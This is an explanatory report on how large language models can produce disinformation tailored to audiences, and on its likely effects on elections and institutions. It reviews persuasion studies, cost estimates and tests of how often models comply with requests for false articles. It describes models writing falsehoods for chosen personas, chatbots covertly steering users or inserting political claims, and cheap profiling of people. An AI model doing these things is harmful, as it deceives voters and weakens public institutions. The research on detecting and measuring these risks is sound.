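# Personalised disinformation written by large language models and its effects on elections, institutions and the law

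## What personalised disinformation is and how a language model produces it

Personalised disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive and tailored to the concerns, traits or beliefs of its intended readers. Political operatives wrote such material by hand long before computers could help. Large language models (LLMs) are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write in response to instructions. Since about 2020, they have been able to do much of the writing. People disagree about whether that endangers elections, public institutions and the rule of law (government under public, equally applied laws, which independent courts enforce and people generally obey).

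Intent separates disinformation from misinformation. The European Commission's *Online disinformation* defines disinformation as false or misleading content that people spread to deceive or to secure economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent. The same forged quotation is disinformation when the forger posts it and misinformation when someone who believes it forwards it. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does. It can use disinformation, misinformation or true statements.

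Personalisation concerns what a message contains. In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) start from Blom's older definition of personalising a system as changing it to increase "its personal relevance to an individual". For disinformation, they loosen this to content that appeals to the concerns and emotions of a specific target group. An article written for "rural parents" therefore counts, even if its writer had no particular parent in mind.

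Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people based on data about them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which covers political advertising, describes targeting as addressing an advertisement only to a specific person or group, or excluding them, on the basis of personal data, "usually with tailored content". The data may include inferred traits. The word "usually" matters because tailoring and targeting can each occur without the other. A campaign can write a version for pensioners and post it where anyone may read it, or it can send a generic advertisement only to pensioners. An LLM helps directly with tailoring but only indirectly with targeting.

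Personalisation is not wrong in itself, since a health service that writes differently to teenagers and to their grandparents is personalising too. Whether it is wrong depends on the kind of influence involved. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) applies the distinction to AI. On its account, rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, treats deception as a special case of manipulation in which the speaker deliberately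 causes a false belief. It also separates the harm of the process, which bypasses a person's judgement whether or not the manipulation succeeds, from the harm of the outcome, which occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action in a way that harms them.

On this account, a personalised falsehood is manipulation even when it looks like an argument. An invented statistic resembles a reason, but it deceives even a reader who weighs it carefully. Choosing the true fact that a dairy farmer cares about most is also tailoring, but it leaves the farmer's judgement intact. True facts arranged to mislead fall in between, and researchers do not always classify them the same way in experiments.

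### Before language models

The best-documented case of disinformation tailored to its audiences predates LLMs. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation with close links to the Kremlin, began posting on Twitter for a domestic audience in 2009 and turned to the American public in 2013. *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, by Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, analysed data that the platforms gave the US Senate and advertisements that the House of Representatives released. It sorted 2,855 Facebook and Instagram advertisements into 20 audience segments. The largest segment, on African American politics and culture, received 841 advertisements. The IRA urged Black voters to boycott the election. It showed conservative voters fewer but more expensive advertisements and urged them to back Donald Trump. The US Senate Intelligence Committee,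 in *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019), likewise found that the IRA targeted African Americans more than any other group.

The advertisements cost only about $73,711 in total. Ordinary posts from fake pages and accounts spread much further, and Facebook users shared them nearly 31 million times.

The number of times posts were shared is weak evidence that they changed votes, however. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to support Trump, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month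 of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 such posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study is observational and covers only Twitter, so it cannot rule out small effects, or effects on Facebook and Instagram. But its results make it hard to argue that the posts swung the election just because millions of people saw them.

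Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, came to symbolise targeting by personality. It bought commercial data on millions of American voters and added Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge academic. Kogan's quiz app had about 300,000 users and also collected details of their friends. Facebook estimated that this covered up to 87 million people in total. In its marketing material, Cambridge Analytica claimed to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

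Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), examined the company's servers and documents and told Parliament that this claim appeared to be exaggerated. The company had mainly used standard, freely available software, and its own staff doubted what its leaders were saying in public. Its models had some success at predicting the traits of people in their training data, but their accuracy on anyone new "was likely much lower". The ICO suspected that political campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, was used in a specific part of a campaign. The case shows that data was collected on a huge scale, but it is very weak evidence that psychological targeting worked.

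Both organisations depended on people to write the messages. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how much of that work OpenAI's GPT-3 could do across six tasks. GPT-3 excelled at producing many short variations on a theme. Within minutes, a person working with the model could write credible messages aimed at racial or religious groups, and the model's output drew on stereotypes and racist language. In a survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. The result therefore reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety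 of the IRA". CSET regarded its findings as a low-end estimate, and models have improved greatly since.

### Where the model saves work

A personalised disinformation campaign repeats a few basic steps. The operators choose a false narrative, then describe an audience or infer its traits from data. They give the model this description, which researchers call a persona, with details such as a country, an age group or a political leaning. The model writes a version of the narrative for each persona. The operators spread these versions through accounts, websites or advertisements, watch how readers react, and adjust the next round.

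Suppose someone wants the residents of a made-up town, Nether Wick, to believe a false claim that the council will remove every chair from the public library. A version written for a pensioner might open in the reading room on a weekday morning, describe bad knees and the walk from the bus stop, and include a complaint that nobody consulted people who have paid their taxes for forty years. A version for a student might be a short, irritated post, published three weeks before exams, with complaints about having nowhere to revise for four hours and about the money spent on standing desks. The two versions differ in the feared loss, the grievance and the tone, but they contain the same false claim, which one phone call to the library would refute.

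One person could write those two texts by hand in perhaps an hour, but writing two hundred would take a staff, and this is where an LLM saves the most work. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) contrasts earlier campaigns, which relied on large teams, manual scripting and static messages, with fast generation that needs very little human effort. It adds that small, downloadable models can run on an operator's own machine, where no provider can see how they are used. A model hosted by a provider may refuse to write the text, though finding out how often this happens requires testing the models.

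Delivering disinformation remains roughly as hard as it was before language models. Zugecova and colleagues distinguish a technology's potential for harm from the actual threat. They cite earlier researchers' argument that personalised content needs the same channels as any other content, such as influential accounts, which generative AI does not directly supply. CSET concluded that defenders should concentrate on a campaign's infrastructure, such as fake accounts, more than on who or what wrote the text. A model can sort and summarise replies, which probably makes reactions easier to read, but only once the messages have reached somebody.

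Describing the audience has also become cheaper, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight traits, including age, income and place of residence, from the comments on 520 Reddit profiles. One commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time human readers needed. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves, so the 85% figure measures agreement with careful readers rather than with verified facts about the commenters.

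Text that has nothing to do with politics can still reveal the writer's political leaning. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on other subjects. The test used F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms; a perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on Reddit posts and 0.69 on posts from the debating site Debate.org. The Reddit users had all received approval in partisan forums, so their leaning was probably easier to infer than an average voter's.

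Other experiments attach traits to a real person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) stripped the identifying details from 338 profiles on the forum Hacker News and had an LLM agent, a model that can search the web by itself, look for the owners. It named 226 of them correctly, and about 90% of the names it offered were right, at $1 to $4 a profile. These users had openly linked their accounts to their real names, so more guarded users would be harder to find. Lermen and colleagues stress that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, and that the agent's effect is to lower the cost. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a name and an affiliation and produced a full profile with over 90% factual accuracy, in under ten minutes and for less than $3. That is very little for one target, but profiling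 a constituency of 70,000 voters could cost about $210,000, nearly three times what the IRA spent on the advertisements described above.

### Groups, individuals and conversations

The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) distinguishes simply generating false text from "audience-aware persuasion", which includes several practices that require different amounts of knowledge about the audience.

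A language model can tailor text to a group without any personal data. Zugecova and colleagues used seven groups, including students, seniors and European conservatives, and gave the models either no audience, only the name of a group, or the name with a detailed description. When given only the name "seniors", a model has to rely on its general picture of seniors, which may be little more than a stereotype. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) extends this work to several languages and to adapting text to a social-media platform.

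Tailoring a message to an individual requires facts or guesses about that person, and if these are wrong, the message will not fit. Cambridge Analytica had this problem with its personality predictions. LLMs make guessing easier, and the evidence above suggests they guess fairly well, but a writer still cannot tell from a correct profile alone which message would persuade that person.

Adaptation within a conversation works differently, because the person supplies the information while talking. When someone doubts a claim and says why, the next reply can address that doubt. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* identifies this reciprocal and prolonged exchange as the source of a new kind of risk. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that had a friendly public task but secretly steered the conversation so that users revealed their age or where they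 lived. A study of leaflets written for age groups provides almost no evidence about a chatbot that answers back, and vice versa.

### How researchers measure persuasion

To learn whether a message changed people's views, researchers need to know what they would have thought without it. Researchers usually estimate this by randomly assigning participants to see the message or to join a control group that doesn't, then comparing the two groups.

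Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief about a policy, finance or health question from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question for at least five exchanges with a model that had a covert goal, while a control group read information cards. Everyone rated their belief again and then faced two behavioural tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and the other for money. Because the cards favoured one side, the comparison shows the effect of the conversation relative to slanted reading, not relative to reading nothing.

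Studies report results in different units. On a 0-to-100 scale, a shift from 50 to 54 is 4 points. Changes in shares of people are measured in percentage points, so support that rises from 40% to 44% has gained 4 percentage points, or 10% of its earlier level. Ratios can mislead when the starting level is missing. If readers know only that opposition to sanctions doubled in CSET's survey, they can't tell whether it rose from 5% to 10% or from 30% to 60%.

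Researchers compare studies that use different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far answers spread around their average. If answers have an SD of 25 points, a 5-point shift is 0.2 SD.

The intent-to-treat effect of a message is its average effect on everyone assigned to receive it, including those who never read it. Suppose a campaign emails 1,000 people, 300 open the message, and those 300 move by 10 points while the rest do not move. The effect on readers is 10 points, but the intent-to-treat effect is 3. Laboratory studies pay people to read, so their results are usually closer to the effect on readers than to the intent-to-treat effect that a real campaign would achieve.

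### Four separate questions

People discussing personalised disinformation often confuse four questions: whether a model can produce the text, whether the text reaches people, whether it changes what they believe or do, and whether that change damages an institution, such as an election, a court or the public's willingness to obey the law.

Evidence for one step does not establish the next. Akbulut and colleagues found a gap between production and effect: how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind. The study by Eady and colleagues found a gap between reach and effect. The last step, the effect on institutions, is the least studied and the easiest to assume. When the Senate Intelligence Committee released its findings, its chairman, Richard Burr, described Russia's goal as being to "erode public confidence in the machinery of government",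 which is a statement about intent. To learn whether confidence fell, and whether the campaign was the reason, researchers would need measurements of the institutions themselves.

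## Theoretical arguments for and against a serious threat

Both sides of this debate accept that a language model can write a tailored falsehood, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over five years, and the panel put false information among the five most severe. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, call fears about AI and misinformation overblown. The panel's ratings record expert belief, so they cannot settle the question, and examining each side's premises is more useful.

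### The case for alarm

The first premise is that a model makes each message cheaper. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, compare an operator who writes every post with one who only reviews a model's drafts and throws away the bad ones. If running the model costs almost nothing, it saves money whenever

posts reviewed per hour ÷ posts written per hour > 1 ÷ share of drafts that are usable

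Suppose an operator earns $20 an hour and can either write 10 posts in that time or review 100 drafts from a language model. A human-written post costs $2. If one draft in five is usable, the operator reviews five drafts at 20 cents each to get one post, for a total of $1. If nine in ten are usable, the cost falls to about 22 cents. Reviewing is cheaper than writing as long as more than one draft in ten is usable. Goldstein and colleagues used the one-in-five figure for the models of 2022, and at that rate even those models easily met this condition. An operator with low standards can skip the review.

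Cheaper text should also let more people run campaigns. One researcher, without a state or a company behind him, trained a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and then published more than 30,000 of its posts there. But operators still have to pay for accounts and advertising, so if writing takes up a fifth of a campaign's spending, free text saves only that fifth.

Foreign operators often give themselves away by getting the local language or style wrong. Goldstein and colleagues note that some operations came to light because a fake persona used slang that no real member of the community would use. A language model can prevent many of these mistakes, especially in languages that are well represented in its training data. But domestic politicians and parties, who are major sources of disinformation, already know the local language and style, so this argument applies to only part of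 the problem.

A model can also word every message differently. Platforms have caught many campaigns because their accounts posted identical text, known as "copypasta". Repetition can also expose longer writing. The Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran as a front, was exposed after an editor noticed that its invented journalists were plagiarising one another. With a model, a small group can avoid such repetition and look much larger than it is. This makes detection harder but not impossible, because platforms can still look for accounts that share infrastructure or act together. CSET advises targeting the fake accounts, which works however the posts are worded.

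The CSET researchers, quoted by Vice, suggest that variety might also help by raising the odds that one of many narratives goes viral. If each story had a 0.1% chance of going viral and the chances were independent, a thousand stories would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But the chances are probably not independent, because the stories compete for the same readers.

The most ambitious premise is that simulated agreement can change people's opinions. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence.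 On this view, no single post has to be persuasive. If forty residents of Nether Wick appear to be angry about the library chairs, but one operator runs thirty-five of the accounts, a reader may count forty opinions when at most six people are behind them.

Schroeder and colleagues then describe how a swarm could weaken institutions by spreading small doubts about an electoral commission, a court or a statistics office. Confidence in official procedures would fall, and the public would become readier to accept a postponed election or a rejected result. They say these steps depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. Each step needs its own evidence, and they offer much more for the early steps, which concern what the software can do, than for the last.

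They also answer the objection that the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They say that relying on human staff limited how much the operation could spend, how fast it could post and how often it could try something new. This reply is reasonable but probably incomplete, because more posts of the same kind would mostly have reached the same strong Republicans, who already leaned towards Trump. A swarm would have to be better at reaching other people's feeds. They expect it to do this by mapping social networks and joining receptive communities, but that is a projection.

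### The sceptical case

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that there is little demand for more misinformation. It is already abundant, free and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small and very active minority, distinguished by strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, consumes most of it. These people can already find as many false stories as they want, and attention is finite, so most additional misinformation will go unread.

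This is a good argument about articles on websites, which people choose to read. It is weaker against a stranger who joins a gardening group, talks about gardening for three months and then brings up the council, because nobody in the group went looking for misinformation. The finite supply of attention still limits how many such groups an operator can usefully enter.

On quality, Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that propagandists could already make a fake look professional and often didn't bother, perhaps because polish can make a post seem less authentic. They also argue that if someone sees fifty reliable items for every false one, and AI makes the reliable items 2% more appealing, the false item has to become 100% more appealing to match their total gain. They estimate that the actual ratio of reliable to false items is between 20 and 100. But the calculation covers all the information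 an average person sees, while a campaign may care only about one district in one week.

Their doubts about AI's persuasive power have held up less well against later studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters.

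On personalisation, sceptics argue that generative AI does not improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person, which is still true. They cite evidence that microtargeting has small effects that vary with the context, partly because many recipients ignore political messages, and newer experiments mostly support this. They also argued that models cannot truly personalise because they hold no direct information about their users, but this quickly became outdated. Models can now infer a good deal from a person's posts, and commercial chatbots often draw on earlier conversations.

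The 2023 essay mentions in a footnote that chatbots could pose as humans, form relationships with people and only then feed them misinformation, but it sets this possibility aside as entirely speculative. Much of the current worry is about something similar.

Simon (2026) has since changed his emphasis. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, he accepts that AI persuasion is real and cites a British experiment with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations moved attitudes by about 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. He now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. Most of the evidence above does not test this claim, because it comes from people who had already agreed to take part in a study. The exception is the work of Chen, Kalla and colleagues, who also advertised a chatbot to the public and found that very few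 of the people who saw the advertisement talked to it, which supports Simon's claim. The claim is also consistent with the lack of visible effects in real campaigns so far, which is the main puzzle in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026).

The best reply is that some chatbots already have people's attention, so whoever controls a popular one does not need to buy an audience. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. The insertions were clumsy and people noticed, but they showed that a chatbot can deliver political claims to people who asked about something else. Outsiders may also be able to influence what chatbots say. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which repeats articles across hundreds of sites with few human visitors, apparently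 so that programs that collect text for language models will pick them up.

The sceptics also admit that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they cannot rule out larger harm elsewhere. Demand for conspiracy theories is higher in more corrupt countries, which suggests that the average user in those studies is a poor guide to the rest of the world. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) have since discussed the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

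### Receiving and accepting

The two sides are largely arguing about different steps of one process, which the political scientist John Zaller described in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person must receive a message, meaning encounter and understand it, before they can accept or reject it.

*John Zaller's RAS Model*, from Masaryk University, sets out two of Zaller's axioms that are relevant here. Under the reception axiom, the more mentally engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. Under the resistance axiom, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.

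Under the two axioms, people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at spotting the hostile ones. Suppose a false claim reaches 10% of the least engaged voters and half of those accept it, so it persuades 5% of the group. Among moderately engaged voters, it reaches 50% and persuades 30% of them, or 15% of the group. Among the most engaged, it reaches 90% but persuades only 5% of them, or 4.5% of the group. The claim persuades the largest share of the middle group, even though the most engaged voters are easier to reach and the least engaged are easier to persuade.

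For personalised disinformation, the resistance axiom may be the more worrying of the two. A falsehood written in the vocabulary of the reader's own side, from an account that seems to belong to a neighbour, lacks the signs that would normally put the reader on guard. This follows from the model but needs testing. Concealing that the speaker is a machine seems to achieve little, because when Chen, Kalla and colleagues had a chatbot claim to be human, it was no more persuasive than when it identified itself as an AI. Their experiment did not test the effect of concealing a partisan source.

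Opponents also respond with their own messages. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing flows of messages. If both parties in an election use equally good chatbots with equal reach, much of the effect should cancel out. The danger is greater when one side has a channel that the other lacks.

### A worked calculation

Zaller's two steps can be turned into a rough formula, with reception split into being reached and paying attention:

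votes moved = electorate × share reached × share who engage × effect

The effect here is the change, in percentage points, in how many of the engaged people vote the way the operator wants.

A campaign that has to find its own audience might reach 10% of an electorate of one million, all of whom vote, with advertisements for a persuasive chatbot. If 5% of those reached have a conversation, and the conversation has a 10-point effect, the result is 100,000 people reached, 5,000 conversations and 500 votes.

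The last two assumptions both favour the campaign. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. That rate would cut the 500 votes to about 90. The 10-point effect is roughly what Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports from experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. But a shift in opinion may not change a vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote for the other one. Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) raises a similar doubt about the opinions that party leaders instil in their supporters, who "parrot the party line, but do not vote it".

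If a chatbot that 30% of the electorate already uses were given covert instructions that moved its users by 1 point on average, it would reach 300,000 people and move 3,000 votes. This calculation has no separate engagement term because the 1-point figure is an intent-to-treat effect, averaged over all users, including those with whom the chatbot never raised the subject.

| Scenario | Reached | Engage | Effect (percentage points) | Votes moved |
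|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign finds its own audience | 100,000 | 5% | 10 | 500 |
| The same, with the engagement seen on Meta | 100,000 | 0.9% | 10 | about 90 |
| Chatbot that people already use | 300,000 | in the effect | 1 | 3,000 |
| The same, low end of the field estimate | 300,000 | in the effect | −1.6 | −4,800 |
| The same, high end of the field estimate | 300,000 | in the effect | 3.7 | 11,100 |

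The campaign's conversations are ten times as persuasive as the established chatbot's, but they win a sixth as many votes. Only 5% of the people the campaign reaches start a conversation, so its average effect on everyone it reaches is half a point, compared with 1 point for the established chatbot, which also reaches three times as many people.

Estimates by Chen, Kalla and colleagues show the same pattern. They calculated that talking to all of the roughly 110,000 American users of Prolific, a site that recruits paid survey participants, would win about 5,500 votes if the conversations raised support by 5 percentage points on average. Assuming an effect one-hundredth as large, they estimated that a month of unskippable YouTube advertisements would win about 21,000 votes because the advertisements would reach 42 million people.

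The 3,000 votes are not a forecast. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the 1-point effect with a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. The field experiment measured support for an economic policy rather than votes, and its chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. A real operator would push everyone in the same direction and gain few votes from people who already agreed, which might halve the total in an evenly divided electorate.

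The uncertainty also leaves room for a serious threat, however. The established chatbot would need an average effect of only 0.17 points to match the campaign's 500 votes. The vote estimate in the field experiment, from 2,566 people, had a standard error of 1.36 points, so a similar experiment would need roughly 250 times as many participants to distinguish an effect of 0.17 points from zero. Field experiments of a practical size can therefore rule out a landslide-sized effect but not a shift large enough to decide a very close vote, especially since each voter who switches sides in a two-way race changes the margin by two.

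How serious the threat is depends heavily on who is behind it. An outsider with an excellent chatbot but no audience looks weak on these numbers, much as Simon argues. A company with a popular assistant, or a government that can give that company orders, already has the audience that the outsider would have to buy.

### Harm without a mass audience

Some of the feared harms don't depend on reaching many people. Schroeder and colleagues warn of swarms that harass a politician, journalist or whistleblower with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to the target's replies. Such a campaign succeeds if the target withdraws from public life, even if nobody else changes their mind and the effect under the formula is zero votes.

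Public consultations are open to a similar attack. In 2019 the state of Idaho asked for comments on changes to Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, and a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. In a later experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators replied slightly less often to GPT-3's emails, and on others there was no detectable difference. Scarce attention offers less protection here, because reading letters from the public is part of a legislator's job.

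## Tests of whether models will write falsehoods for a chosen audience

Developers train their models to decline many harmful requests, so a model that can write a tailored falsehood may still refuse. Whether a model will comply is the easiest of the four questions to check, because researchers can test it without deceiving anybody. They send a model many requests for false articles or posts and sort the replies into refusals, false text with a warning, and false text without one. The jailbreak rate is the share of requests that produce false text without a warning.

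In an early demonstration, Menz, Modi and colleagues used one public model to produce 102 blog articles in 65 minutes (*Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance*, 2024). The articles contained more than 17,000 words of falsehoods about vaccines and vaping, aimed at groups such as young adults and young parents. This shows only that one model complied on one occasion. Researchers have to send the same requests with and without a named audience to learn how often models decline and whether naming an audience makes a difference.

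### Refusals with and without an audience

Zugecova and colleagues tested whether models would tailor six false narratives to a chosen audience. The narratives came from a set of 20 that Vykopal and colleagues had used in 2024 to test models without tailoring. Three were about health or supposed poisoning, claiming that people die after COVID-19 vaccination, that cannabis kills cancer, and that planes spray chemtrails. The others were that the EU hides insects in food to make its citizens eat them, that Ukraine hosts secret American biological laboratories, and that the massacre at Bucha was staged. Each of six models wrote three articles for every combination of narrative, target group and type of request. There were seven groups and three types of request, ranging from no audience to a detailed description of one, for a total of 2,268 articles.

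The paper gives refusals of 5.2% with no audience, 4.5% with a name and 3.5% with a description. These are probably shares of all 2,268 articles, not of the 756 for each type of request, because they add up to 13.2% and the six models' refusal rates, which the paper lists separately, average 13.3%. If so, models refused about 15.6% of the requests with no audience, 13.5% of those with a name and 10.5% of those with a description, a fall of about 5 percentage points rather than 1.7.

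Most of this fall seems to come from a single model. Google's Gemma-2-27b declined 66% of all its requests, while GPT-4o declined 1% and none of the other models declined more than 7%, so their rates had little room to fall. A chart in the paper that covers only the tailored requests, of which each model received 252, shows 152 refusals by Gemma. This implies that Gemma declined about 60% of tailored requests and 77% of untailored ones, which would account for roughly three-quarters of the total drop.

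Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*. They gave eight models 324 false narratives and 150 personas in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi, and collected almost 1.6 million texts. Each persona combined one of six countries, one of five generations and one of five political leanings. The youngest generation was aged 12 or under, so a fifth of the personas describe children who cannot vote and in some cases cannot read.

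Overall, the jailbreak rate was 78.2% without a persona and 82.2% with one. Differences between models were far larger than the difference a persona made. In the table, the tailoring score is the average share of the three traits (country, generation and political leaning) that an automatic judge found in a model's texts.

| Model | Jailbreak rate, no persona (%) | Jailbreak rate, persona (%) | Tailoring score (%) |
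|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 87.6 | 96.0 | 57.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.6 | 93.8 | 60.6 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 89.6 | 93.7 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1 | 74.7 | 43.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.5 | 63.6 | 44.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4 | 53.3 | 71.8 |

Llama was the only model whose jailbreak rate fell when the request included a persona. Claude's and Grok's rates hardly changed, and Gemma's rose by 10 percentage points. The rates appear to leave out malformed replies, such as articles that break off or drift into another language, which matters for weaker models such as Vicuna. About 30% of Vicuna's replies to tailored requests were malformed, so about 66% of those requests produced a usable false article. The figure was 93% for Grok and 48% for Claude.

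The evidence that describing an audience causes a model's safeguards to weaken is less strong than both papers imply when they describe it as working like a jailbreak. A request with an audience is longer than one without, and Zugecova and colleagues acknowledge that length might explain some of their result. Leite and colleagues' tailored requests also carried extra instructions about style. Neither experiment had a control request with the same amount of extra text about something other than the reader. The effect also varied by language, from nearly 8 points in English to 0.1 in Hindi, and anyone who attributes it to the persona alone would have to explain that variation.

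For someone running a campaign, the jailbreak rate itself matters more than its 4-point rise. Leite and colleagues spent about $2,900 on nearly 600,000 texts from the three commercial models, or about half a cent per text. Fewer than half of Claude's replies to tailored requests were usable, but each reply cost about half as much as one from Grok, partly because of a bulk discount. A usable article therefore cost about 0.85 cents from either model. At 20 cents a draft, the reviewer in the earlier example would cost more than twenty times as much. So refusals at these rates add almost nothing to the cost of a campaign, unless the models refuse the specific story its organisers want to spread.

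### How well the text fits the audience

A model may agree to tailor an article and then do it badly, so Zugecova and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemma and Llama score every article from 0 (not tailored) to 3 (well tailored). Five of the researchers also scored 109 articles by hand. The average human and average model scores had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Individual humans agreed with each other less well, at 0.62. Averaging several scores removes some of the noise in each, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models are better judges than people.

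By these scores, every model except Falcon, the most outdated of the six, mostly produced well-tailored articles when it did not refuse. Describing the target group in detail improved the scores. Articles for European conservatives scored highest, and those for students and urban residents scored lowest.

It is much less clear that real conservatives or students would agree. The human raters used the same group descriptions that the models received in the detailed requests, and the researchers had written these with help from language models. They described seniors, for example, as nostalgic and sceptical of change. A very nostalgic article would therefore score well for seniors, even if an actual pensioner found it patronising. Zugecova and colleagues considered asking members of the groups but decided against it, because that would have meant showing disinformation to the people it was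 meant to appeal to.

People also disagree about what counts as tailored. Leite and colleagues had pairs of annotators label 424 texts and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, depending on the language, for whether a model had refused, added a warning or complied. It ranged from 0.10 in Hindi to 0.48 in Portuguese for whether a text was tailored, even after the researchers had reduced a three-level scale to yes or no. After a third annotator settled the disagreements, 120 (44%) of the 270 texts with neither a refusal nor a warning counted as tailored.

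Qwen, one of the eight models in the test, then labelled the full set as an automatic judge. It reached an F1 score of 0.68 against the human labels. Leite and colleagues recount an earlier finding by Vykopal and colleagues that GPT-4 could help to judge articles in bulk but was unreliable on single ones. The tailoring scores in the table above may therefore be inaccurate. The broad ordering is probably right, because the gap between Grok and Vicuna is 50 points, but the gap of a few points between Gemma and Llama means very little.

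The scores also suggest that, for most models, a reader's country is easier to write for than their generation. Grok and GPT-4o reflected country in about 99% of their texts, which a model can do by mentioning a city or a nationality. Claude reflected country in 88% of its texts and generation in 52%. When models did adapt to an age group, their vocabulary changed fairly predictably. Words about memory, such as "remember", were about one standard deviation more common in English articles for baby boomers than in untailored ones, and articles for Generation Z had more internet slang.

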